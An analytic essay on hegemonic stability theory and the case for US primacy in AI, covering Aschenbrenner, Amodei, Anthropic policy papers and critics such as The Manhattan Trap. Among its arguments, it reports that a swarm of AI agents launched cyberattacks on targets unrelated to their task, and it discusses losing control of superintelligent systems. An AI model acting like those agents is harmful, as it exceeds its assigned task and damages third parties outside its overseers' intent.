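# Hegemonic stability theory and the dispute over US primacy in AI

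## What Kindleberger and Gilpin claimed

Hegemonic stability theory is the claim that international order is more likely to arise and last when one state is far stronger than the rest. No world government exists to make states keep their agreements, lend to one another in a crisis or stay at peace, so any rules they follow need some other support. In this theory, that support comes from a hegemon, a state so much stronger than the others that it can set and uphold the rules of the international system. The Greek word originally meant the leader of a coalition, as DeLong notes in *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*.

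Two periods suggested the theory. In the late nineteenth century, Britain dominated world finance and most major currencies had a fixed value in gold. After the Second World War, the United States stood behind the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates. Both arrangements lasted for decades, whereas the years between the world wars had no such leader and ended in depression. The economist Charles Kindleberger built an economic argument on this contrast in 1973, and the political scientist Robert Gilpin published a political one in 1981. A third scholar, Robert Keohane, coined the theory's name in a 1980 paper but, according to *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008), did not agree with the theory.

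The theory is relevant to AI because some writers on AI policy want to base global governance on a clear American lead in the most capable systems and the chips they depend on. Few of these writers mention Kindleberger or Gilpin. The two men were explaining different things, so whether the theory helps the writers' case depends on whose version is used.

### Kindleberger on the 1930s

Before becoming a professor, Kindleberger worked at the US State Department on what became the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe. In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939*, he tried to explain why the slump that began in 1929 spread so widely and lasted so long. He argued that the world economy was prone to instability and nobody was steadying it. Mehrling (2015), in *The World in Depression, a Money View*, quotes the revised edition: "Britain could not act as a stabilizer, and the United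 States would not." Britain had steadied the world economy before 1914 and was still willing to, but the First World War had left it without the means. The United States had the means, but domestic politics made it unwilling to use them.

According to the summary of Kindleberger's book in Kirkus Reviews (1973), by the early 1930s Britain had turned towards the Commonwealth and wanted to manage its own currency freely, while the United States put domestic demands first. President Roosevelt then refused to lead at the World Economic Conference of 1933, and in Mehrling's reading of the book that refusal guaranteed that the depression would drag on. Each country looked after its own interests, which harmed them all, and the monetary agreement that three governments reached in 1936 was too small and came too late.

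Kindleberger thought a stabiliser had to accept "an undue share of the burdens of the system". The 1973 edition gives it three functions:

1. It keeps its market relatively open to goods that producers elsewhere cannot sell, so that countries whose export prices have collapsed still earn something.
2. It lends abroad for the long term against the business cycle, so that foreign credit does not dry up just as export earnings fall.
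3. It lends for the short term in a financial crisis, when other lenders are pulling out.

The revised edition of 1986 adds two more:

4. It polices a relatively stable system of exchange rates.
5. It ensures that governments coordinate their macroeconomic policies.

The list of five functions dates from 1986, though it often circulates as if it dated from 1973. Cohen, who works from the first edition, gives only three, while the quotation site Quotewise reproduces the sentence with all five without naming an edition. A rich country can perform the first three functions with its own ports and its own money. The two added later depend on what other governments do, so the stabiliser also needs some authority over them.

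Short-term lending in a crisis is the least intuitive of the five, and *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis* (Eichengreen 1996) explains it with an example. A country has $20 billion of debt in foreign currency and $8 billion of reserves. As long as investors hold on to the debt, the country can pay the interest indefinitely. If they all demand their money at once, it can repay only 40 per cent of the debt. Each investor therefore has good reason to demand repayment as soon as others do, and a government that would otherwise have stayed solvent defaults. A lender known to have enough cash removes that reason. Eichengreen, an economic historian, had earlier criticised Kindleberger's claim that weak American leadership caused the depression, but here he defends Kindleberger's view that financial markets can be unstable even when everyone in them is rational.

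He also points out that Kindleberger meant to interpret one historical episode, and that others turned the interpretation into a theory for almost every setting in which nations interact. Kindleberger did give them some encouragement, because the book's most quoted line is a general claim that for the world economy to be stabilised, "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

### Why nobody else pays

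The argument for a single stabilizer comes from the economics of public goods. A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not reduce. Clean air is the usual example, and Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) point out in *Choosing How to Cooperate* that polluters breathe it too. Kindleberger treated international economic stability as a public good. A country that raises its tariffs in a slump still benefits if others keep their markets open. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it is called free riding. Webb and Krasner (1989) conclude in *Hegemonic Stability Theory* that in a world of only small and medium-sized countries, all are tempted to free ride, so the world gets less stability than it needs.

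The economist Mancur Olson had described the exception in 1965. In what he called a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from a public good to pay for it alone. Suppose a good costs 100 to supply and yields benefits worth 300 across all states, half of which go to one state. That state gains 50 even if it pays the full cost, so it pays, and the other states receive the remaining 150 in benefits for free.

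If the same 300 were divided equally among five states, each would receive 60. A state that paid the full cost of 100 alone would lose 40, so none would do it. If they split the cost, each would pay 20 and gain 40, but each could gain the full 60 by letting the other four pay. If they can't enforce a bargain, they may end up without the good, even though it is worth three times what it costs.

In this example, a state will pay by itself if its share of the 300 is above 100, a third of the total, but not if it is below. Order can therefore fail without anyone becoming hostile or foolish. If the leading state's share falls from 50 per cent to 30, its gain drops to 90, which no longer covers the cost, even though the world as a whole would benefit as much as before. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, describes the theory this way, as holding that the reliable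 supply of free trade required a distribution of power like that inside a privileged group.

The theory caught on in the 1970s because many scholars concluded that American hegemony was ending and that the rules it had supported would collapse next. Cohen reports that the US share of world output fell from a third in 1950 to less than a quarter twenty-five years later. In 1971 the United States also stopped converting dollars into gold, which brought down Bretton Woods. With hindsight, Cohen judges that these scholars overrated the decline. Much of it was other countries recovering from the war, and most of the downward trends had levelled off by the end of the 1980s.

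Olson's model does not fully explain Kindleberger's own example, though. It predicts that a state will provide a public good alone if it gains enough from doing so. If the United States was in that position in 1930, it should have stabilised the world economy, but it did not. Either it stood to gain less than its size suggests, or its politicians did not see the gain or could not act on it. Olson's model covers the first possibility but not the second. Kindleberger's explanation needs a country both able and willing to act, and the theory of public goods accounts for willingness only where governments correctly calculate and pursue the national interest.

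### Gilpin's cycle

In *War and Change in World Politics*, Gilpin (1981) tries to explain how the whole arrangement of territory, rank and rules among states forms and breaks down, with economic order as only one part of it. He defines power simply as the military, economic and technological capabilities of states. Using a method from economics, he treats governments as if they weighed costs against benefits, while granting that statesmen do not actually decide that way.

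Gilpin starts with a stable international system, which he defines as one that no state believes it would profit from trying to change. Many states may dislike the rules, but they accept them because they expect to lose more than they would gain by changing them. Gilpin's example is the settlement that the European powers reached at the Congress of Vienna after the Napoleonic wars. It survived limited conflicts and much diplomatic manoeuvring until the economic, technological and political upheavals of the late nineteenth century brought it down.

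Gilpin argues that the international system becomes unstable mainly because states grow at different rates. If new rules would be worth 50 to a rising state but cost it 80 to force through, it accepts the old ones. Once growth in its strength halves the cost to 40, it has a reason to act, even though its aims haven't changed. Gilpin expects such a state to press for change through territorial, political or economic expansion until the cost of a further step equals or exceeds the benefit.

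The dominant state has also expanded until going further brings no net benefit. From then on, Gilpin assumes, the cost of maintaining the status quo tends to rise faster than the economic capacity to support it. In the chapter *Equilibrium and Decline*, he applies this to the empires, hegemonies and great powers that have governed international systems and then fallen. Much of his argument depends on this assumption, because it makes decline the normal fate of a dominant state, not necessarily the result of bad policy. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, offers some support from the narrower field of monetary history, concluding that a hegemon's willingness to stabilise the system at one time tends to undermine its capacity to do so later.

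Sooner or later the rules and the distribution of power no longer match. Borders, trading arrangements and the ranking of states still reflect who was strong at the last settlement, while actual strength has moved elsewhere. Gilpin allows that states can adjust peacefully at this point. He finds, however, that throughout history change has come chiefly through hegemonic war, his term for a war that settles who will dominate the system and govern it. The peace settlement redraws territory and rewrites the rules to suit the new distribution of power. The system is at rest again, and the cycle can start over. (Power transition theory, a close relative, concentrates on the stage at which the challenger catches up.)

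Gilpin offered the cycle as a framework of generalisations from history, which he had not tested scientifically. He said he could not use it to predict when change would come or what course it would take. Anyone who applies it to a new rivalry can therefore use it only to identify what to watch.

### Who pays and who rules

Kindleberger explains who pays for economic order, while Gilpin explains who rules and why that rule ends. Both use the word "stability", but for different conditions, either of which can exist without the other. Kindleberger means that the world economy does not collapse, and Gilpin means that no state finds it worthwhile to overturn the system.

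Kindleberger and Gilpin also disagree about why a dominant state chooses to lead. Cohen quotes Gilpin, who later recalled that Kindleberger, as a liberal economist, believed the United States was pursuing "cosmopolitan goals". Gilpin and Stephen Krasner, a political scientist who had applied a similar argument to trade, interpreted the same policy as serving the national interest. Webb and Krasner add that Gilpin and Krasner accepted the reasoning about public goods but gave more weight to how economic exchange affects the power of states.

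Kindleberger and Gilpin therefore saw different dangers. Kindleberger feared that no country would lead, as in 1930, when the one country able to do so declined. In his account, a hegemon can hold the system together if it remains willing to lead and pays its share. Gilpin's hegemon can do its job well and still fall behind, because the costs of the job rise and other states grow. Gilpin is also less strict about the number of leaders: he allows that a "state or states" may govern after a hegemonic war, whereas Kindleberger wanted exactly one stabiliser. In a later article, *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (1988), however, Gilpin described a stable system as one with a clear hierarchy and an unchallenged leading power.

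In 1985 Duncan Snidal named two kinds of leadership that the theory had not kept separate. Under benevolent hegemony, the dominant state bears the burden of maintaining order and every participant benefits. Under coercive hegemony, it forces weaker states to contribute, and most or even all of the benefit goes to the hegemon. Eichengreen compares the two to the carrot and the stick: a benevolent hegemon in effect rewards other states for staying in the system, and a coercive one threatens to retaliate if they leave. Kindleberger's stabiliser is benevolent, while Gilpin's dominant state, which arranges the rules to suit itself, can easily be coercive.

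The earlier figures show how widely the two can differ. If the large state pays the full cost of 100, it nets 50 and leaves the others with 150. If it makes them pay 90 of the 100, it nets 140 and they keep 60 between them. If it charges them 150 for the order they live under, they gain nothing. Gilpin would still count that system as stable as long as the others would lose more by resisting than by submitting.

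## The case for American primacy in AI

Writers who want the United States to stay well ahead in AI rarely cite hegemonic stability theory, but many of them reason along its lines. Their full case has five premises:

1. The most advanced AI will give the country that leads in it a decisive economic and military advantage.
2. In a close race, nobody will take the time to make AI safe.
3. A wide lead buys that time, and bargaining power as well.
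4. The United States would use its lead to set rules for AI and enforce them.
5. Without an American lead, either China will lead or there will be no order at all.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who went on to run an investment fund, combined all five in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since argued for its own version.

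### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best humans in nearly every field, to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers. This might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He used the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the effect of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. But the coalition's technology was twenty to thirty years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 killed and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 killed and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

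He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the military advantage in the Gulf War. He also expected such a lead to let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used, for instance by finding its submarines and sabotaging its launchers with tiny drones. The Gulf War is not evidence for that last claim, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

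He also wanted an American lead for safety reasons. He feared that people would lose control of AI systems smarter than themselves, and that terrorists or states such as North Korea would get hold of cheap new weapons. Dealing with these dangers might mean pausing for six months just when progress was fastest. A country two years ahead could pause and still be 18 months ahead, but one only two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would probably not pause.

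Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a delay of months might leave it behind for good. He contrasted such a treaty with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by cheating. With AI, he argued, a few months of secret work might give one side a decisive lead, and each side would expect the other to try for it.

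He modeled his alternative on nuclear non-proliferation. In his telling, other countries accepted limits on weapons in exchange for American help with peaceful nuclear technology, and American military power backed the bargain. In the AI version, once an American victory was certain, Washington would promise China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for non-proliferation and safety rules. China would accept because it had nothing better to hope for, and the offer would also make a last-ditch attack less tempting.

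The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a weaker precedent than Aschenbrenner suggests. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and kept its own arsenal under it, so this was a case of two rivals jointly restraining third countries. Aschenbrenner needs a case in which one great power restrained the other.

Most of the reasoning about power follows Gilpin. He held that an international system is stable when no state expects to gain from challenging it, and in Aschenbrenner's scenario China accepts the deal for that reason. The fear of Chinese leadership also fits Gilpin's account, in which the dominant state arranges the rules to suit itself. Aschenbrenner adds that a dictator with an obedient robotic army and police would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt, so the regime might never end.

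A close AI race is more like the 1930s as Kindleberger described them, when each country protected itself and all suffered. He also feared having no leader, and he thought a strong enough country could bear costs that the others would not.

The premise that the United States would use its lead to govern draws on both Gilpin and Kindleberger. Gilpin expects a dominant state to write the rules, but only Kindleberger asks whether it will be willing to take on the burden of maintaining order, and in 1930 the United States was not. The argument for this premise is thin. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone with such power would be terribly tempted to use it to crush opposition, and he can only hope that the American constitutional tradition will prevent this.

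### Amodei's "unipolar world"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closer to the vocabulary of international relations, though he did not name the theory. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had nearly matched some American models at lower cost, his *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* defended the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought American companies would certainly have the chips, and that if China had them too, the world would be bipolar. He did not expect the balance to last, because China could put more talent and money into military uses and had a larger industrial base.

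Amodei argued that if China could not get the chips, there would be a "unipolar world", at least for a time, in which only the United States and its allies had such systems. He was unsure how long this would last, but thought a temporary lead might become a durable one because AI can help to build better AI. He thought that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000, worth roughly $1 billion. He granted that a purchase of that size can be hidden, but argued that hiding $100 billion would be much harder.

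404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* describes Amodei's argument as an ultimatum in which the world must choose between an all-powerful American AI and an all-powerful Chinese one. That is a fair description of the main text, in which Amodei explains who would lead but says little about what the leader would owe others. He softens this in a footnote, where he writes that everyone should benefit from AI, including people in China, and that the aim is only to keep authoritarian countries from military dominance. The main text thus follows Gilpin's version of the theory, and the shared benefits that Kindleberger would have cared about are in the footnote.

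### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, presents this choice as two scenarios. It puts American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, a small lead given how few advanced chips China makes. According to one analysis it cites, Huawei's chip output will provide 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

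Anthropic attributes the small gap partly to Chinese talent and partly to two workarounds. Chinese companies smuggle in American chips or use them remotely in data centres abroad, and they copy American models by "distillation", collecting a model's answers on a massive scale and training another model on them. The paper estimates that the lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months if Washington stopped both.

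In the first scenario, Washington has done so. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American laboratory makes a major advance, China can't match it until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set the rules. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, and American strength deters aggression. The leading coalition's advantage attracts more countries, which extends its lead, and Washington gains leverage to get Beijing to agree to terms on AI governance and trade.

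In the second scenario, the loopholes have stayed open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China compensates by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers have broken into critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries by offering cheap, good-enough models, which gives Beijing influence over those markets. Companies on both sides feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

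Anthropic asks for three kinds of policy:

- tighter export controls, with more money for enforcement, covering smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment;
- restrictions on access to American models, a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and permission for companies to share information about them;
- government support for exporting American AI.

Unlike Aschenbrenner, the company supports talks with Chinese experts on safety now, although it thinks they will go best when the United States is far ahead. It also warns that the word "race", which it uses itself, can falsely suggest a finish line. Without one, the company's argument is harder to reconcile with Gilpin, because the leader has to keep spending to stay ahead. Gilpin assumed that those costs tend to outgrow the means to meet them, while the paper's self-reinforcing coalition depends on the opposite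 assumption.

Anthropic borrows one term directly from the economics of public goods, writing that distillation lets Chinese laboratories "free-ride" on American research. The term fits only loosely, because access to a model is an excludable good, which the seller can withhold from chosen users. Two of the paper's three policies are meant to keep chips and models from China more effectively.

Anthropic also has money at stake in these policies. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, action against distillation protects its product, and export support would widen its market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic has also lost some business because of the policy. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said it was the only leading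 developer that refused to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The argument may still be right, but the estimate of 12 to 24 months comes from a company with a financial interest in the policies.

### How a lead might be spent

A lead held for safety is worth having only if somebody eventually uses it to slow down. Anthropic's 2028 paper says little about when to do so. Amodei (2026) took up the question in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had changed his mind about speed because AI was now doing much of the work of building its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States could take part in a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead.

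The plan has three steps: companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and companies jointly limit the pace of development, and the United States seeks coordination with China. In November, Amodei (2026) added principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejected a pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wanted to keep the export controls while Washington talked to Beijing.

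Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh adds in a second instalment that the government could block a training run as well as a release. An agency would hold back models that reached dangerous levels of ability without matching safeguards.

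If each 90-day wait set American AI back by its full length while China carried on, two waits would use up about six months of the American lead. A 12-month lead would survive that, but a lead of "several months" might not, which explains why Amodei pairs slowing down at home with tighter controls abroad. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei considers the present advantage large enough for reasonable precautions and backs three bills on chips. Mowshowitz agrees with him on this but considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, and objects that the company speeds up the race by trying to lead it.

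Leavy (2026) takes the opposite side in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. *America First*, a newsletter essay, starts from the claim that only the United States can produce a frontier model and asks whether the country could therefore slow AI progress on its own. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think that China will never sign a deal that leaves it permanently second, so Washington should use threats to get terms that bind both countries. In Aschenbrenner's plan, by contrast, China signs because it has already lost.

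Investors do not seem to have viewed Amodei's plan as a sacrifice. Parekh reports that shares in Anthropic, now a listed company, rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news.

### Three versions of the case

Supporters of US leadership in AI want it for different reasons. Some see dominance as a national aim in itself. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and one of the plan's goals is to export the American "technology stack", meaning chips, models and software together. *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin, 2026), an op-ed by a Republican congressman, takes a similar view, with a headline that calls for doing "whatever it takes" to win.

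Supporters of American primacy in AI disagree about what to sell abroad. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes one camp that would keep the best technology at home and another that would "flood the zone", selling it everywhere so that it becomes the world's standard. The second camp worries that strict controls encourage other countries to develop competing technology. Phenomenal World (2025) recounts that when the Trump administration loosened its chip controls on China in 2025, security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration protested that it was endangering the American edge.

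Either policy might make the United States a hegemon. But chips and models are excludable goods, so selling them does not guarantee any benefit to countries that do not buy them. This version of the case for primacy therefore includes the dominant state Gilpin describes but not the public good Kindleberger describes, so it is not a full hegemonic stability argument.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want an American lead for the sake of safety, which does promise a public good. If American caution prevented a catastrophe, every country would benefit, including those that had contributed nothing, though how far AI safety is a public good is disputed. The United States would bear the burden by accepting months of delay, much as Kindleberger's stabiliser did by lending and keeping its markets open. Anthropic's 2028 paper combines this safety argument with the export strategy, so it belongs partly to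 both versions.

Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law and AI, went further in 2024 with his essay "Chips for Peace", whose title echoes Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024) summarises his proposal that the United States and its allies regulate the AI supply chain to promote safe development. They would also regulate their own developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and coordinate to stop outsiders from undercutting these commitments.

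O'Keefe's proposal is the closest of the three to what Snidal called benevolent hegemony, although a group of allies would lead. Any safety it provided would be a public good, but most of the shared benefits would be excludable. The allies could use these benefits, such as access to models, to reward countries for accepting the rules. Aschenbrenner's offer to China works similarly, but he would make it only after the United States had won, while O'Keefe would build the sharing into the alliance from the start.

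## The objection that an American lead would not bring stability

Aschenbrenner's plan ends with China accepting American terms because it cannot expect better ones. A rival in that position might instead fight back, and international relations scholars have long disagreed about which response is more likely.

### Two theories about strong states

Balancing means arming or allying against a state because it is too strong. Kenneth Waltz, who built a general theory of international politics around this idea, expected weaker states to balance even against a leader that behaved well, because they could not know how it would behave later. He thought unipolarity, in which one state is far more powerful than the rest, would not last long. He preferred a world with two great powers, each able to watch and match the other. If he was right, other countries will work harder to offset the American lead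 in AI as it grows.

Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, holds that a dominant state faces no serious challenge while it is far ahead. War becomes likely when a rising state that dislikes the existing rules draws close to the dominant one in strength. Researchers who test the theory commonly treat two states as equals once the weaker has 80 per cent of the stronger one's power. A dissatisfied state would therefore wait at 40 per cent but might fight at 85 per cent, when the dominant state might also be tempted to strike first.

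Balancing theory, not power transition theory, predicts that dominance provokes resistance. Power transition theory partly supports the case for primacy, because it treats a wide lead as the safe condition. But it also weakens that case, because if the years in which a lead shrinks are the most dangerous, a lead that cannot last only postpones the danger.

The historical record is too thin to settle this. Germany caught up with Britain economically in the decades before 1914, which fits power transition theory well. But the United States had overtaken Britain earlier, and the two countries never fought over it. The Soviet Union did not come near American output, so the Cold War is a poor example of a power transition. The United States became the only superpower in 1991 because its rival had collapsed, which counts against the claim that hegemons emerge only through war.

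### Getting other countries to comply

Even if nobody attacked, the United States would have to turn its lead into rules that others follow. Its record at the height of its power is mixed. It won the Gulf War, but it withdrew from Somalia in 1994 after losing soldiers in Mogadishu. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect in 2005 although the United States had refused to ratify it. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The tests are the most awkward of these cases for Aschenbrenner, because he models his plan on non-proliferation.

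Afghanistan had less than a thousandth of American economic output, yet after twenty years of war the Taliban returned to power in 2021. A defender of primacy can reply that the United States used only a fraction of its strength in such cases because it had little at stake. A government that feared extinction from a badly made AI would presumably commit more. That is plausible, but it means relying on force when others refuse to cooperate.

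American leadership after 1945 also rested on aid, open markets, alliances, and institutions that many countries regarded as legitimate. Keeping chips and models at home denies other countries some of those benefits. If the United States also became less generous in trade and aid, it might have to rely mainly on threats, as in the coercive hegemony that Snidal described.

Aschenbrenner's nuclear precedent also includes very close calls. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the officer Vasily Arkhipov opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a Soviet submarine that American ships were harassing. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet warning centre, correctly judged that a report of incoming American missiles was false. The United States had seven or eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1962, but by 1983 the Soviet Union had more, so such incidents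 occurred both during American superiority and after it ended. Even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 10 per cent over a decade and 63 per cent over a century, if the years are independent.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against racing from two assumptions that its supporters make. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are well informed, act rationally and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman claim only that anyone who accepts both assumptions should not want to race, not that either is true.

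If AI improved military power gradually, other states could keep up with projects of their own. An American lead would be decisive only if it came in a sudden leap and undermined nuclear deterrence, so that other countries could no longer credibly threaten retaliation. But if China understood this, it would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

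Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rival may not understand what superintelligence would do, which contradicts the second assumption. The project may stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or the rival may believe that it can still win. The third possibility is a serious problem for the case for primacy, because a rival is likely to believe this only if the race is close. A wide American lead, which is supposed to allow time for safety work, would also convince Beijing that waiting is hopeless.

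A country that escapes attack would still face two more dangers. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and control is hardest during the kind of sudden leap that would make the AI decisive. If they kept control, the few people in charge would hold power at home that courts and legislatures could not easily check. Speed and secrecy would make this worse by shutting out the public.

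The paper concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it fears that the other will. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing alone 3, both racing 2, and holding back while the other races 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is above two-thirds. Inspections that raised *p* from 50 to 80 per cent would therefore give it reason to hold back, even if neither country's preferences changed.

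The objection depends on how winning alone ranks against mutual restraint. Aschenbrenner would put winning alone first, since he believes an American victory could be made safe and a Chinese one would be permanent. The three dangers are meant to reverse that ranking, but whether they do depends on how likely each one is. Inspections might also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but in 2026 the companies at the frontier sell their most capable systems as general-purpose products, so inspectors might struggle to identify a forbidden training run.

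The argument also applies only to a race for superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without joining one. The argument is therefore much weaker against selling American chips and models around the world than against Aschenbrenner's policy. Anthropic's hope for a lead with military consequences falls somewhere between the two.

### Restraint and resilience

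Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, doubts that such a decisive moment will come. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* responds to a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expected great powers to sabotage any rival that sought AI dominance, and they wanted to turn that threat into a deterrent called "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

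Mazarr thinks the threat is not credible. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory. Neither would reliably know how far the other had progressed, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. These doubts also weaken the prediction of pre-emptive war in *The Manhattan Trap*, but do not rule it out. A frightened government can attack on bad intelligence, and Mazarr himself warns that such a standoff would encourage misperception.

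In his view, superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields. Discoveries need testing and goods need manufacturing, so even a brilliant model may take years to yield an advantage. He proposes a strategy with four parts:

- Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States shows restraint in using new capabilities.
- American intelligence agencies track foreign progress, along with misuse and loss of control.
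- The United States keeps investing so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- Most importantly, it protects its data centres, infrastructure and population well enough that no attacker could expect to get away with a first strike.

Mazarr draws on the nuclear balance. He argues that each side's ability to retaliate after being hit kept the peace, and that sabotage beforehand would have undermined it. His plan gives up the goal of primacy but still needs heavy spending on AI, which China could mistake for a bid to win. The plan also depends on his forecast that AI will progress gradually. Amodei argues that AI can help build better AI, which suggests faster change. If leaders on either side come to share that view, promises of restraint may not reassure them.

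### How wide a gap would be enough

The best-known defence of unipolarity is William Wohlforth's 1999 article *The Stability of a Unipolar World*. Wohlforth argued that balancing fails when the leader is too far ahead. No single state could match the United States at the time, and a coalition would have been hard to assemble because any country in Europe or Asia that armed heavily would alarm its neighbours before it worried Washington. The lack of a realistic challenger removed one of the main causes of great-power war, the contest for leadership. Lesser states also had more to gain by getting along with the United States than by opposing it.

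If Wohlforth is right, a lead of a few months is too small to bring stability. But he was describing a country that led in economic, military and technological power at once, and an American lead in AI models alone would not recreate that position. China has the world's largest navy and dominates much of manufacturing, so the AI lead would have to be large enough to outweigh those strengths, and Beijing would have to recognise that it was.

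A 12-month American lead could be decisive or nearly worthless, depending on how quickly a country can turn a model into usable power. If new weapons took three years to design, build and deploy, China would have a comparable model two years before the American weapons entered service, and its own weapons would follow a year after them. If superintelligence cut the three years to six months, the American weapons would enter service six months before China had a comparable model.

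In *Engines of Power* (2023), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI with electricity and give a reason to expect the slower case. They argue that general-purpose technologies like these change military power by spreading through a whole economy, which takes a long time and favours the country that adopts them well over the one that invents them first.

Russia and China kept their nuclear weapons in the 1990s, and they could tolerate American superiority partly because it did not threaten to disarm them. The lead that Aschenbrenner wants would threaten to disarm them, which makes it a poor match for the one that Wohlforth thought other states would accept. The United States also reached its position in 1991 without having to pull quickly ahead of a watchful rival, whereas in AI it would have to turn a lead of several months into an overwhelming one while China could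 still respond.

### Whether the lead can last

The size of the American lead depends on the measure used. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated a lead of several months in model capability. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl finds the main American advantage in compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. He writes that American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10 per cent.

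China may be ahead in AI usage. Graham Allison (2026) reported in *Foreign Policy* in August that Chinese models handled almost two-thirds of global AI use, counted in tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. He put their prices at about 1 per cent of American ones. Token counts exaggerate the importance of cheap models, which people use for bulk work, so they are weak evidence of who has the most capable system, but they are relevant to whose technology becomes the world's standard.

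A sevenfold advantage in compute may give a shorter lead than it seems to. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. If China learned of every improvement immediately, it could match today's best American model with a seventh of the compute in about 13 months. It would take less time if China's supply of chips also grew, and more if American companies kept their methods secret. The calculation is crude, because countries do not put all their chips into one training run, but it suggests why a large gap in hardware can coexist with a modest gap in model ability.

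In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Export controls can restrict chips more easily than ideas, so this weakens the case that they would preserve a long American lead. But Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and if AI systems increasingly do the research themselves, the country with more chips can run more of those systems.

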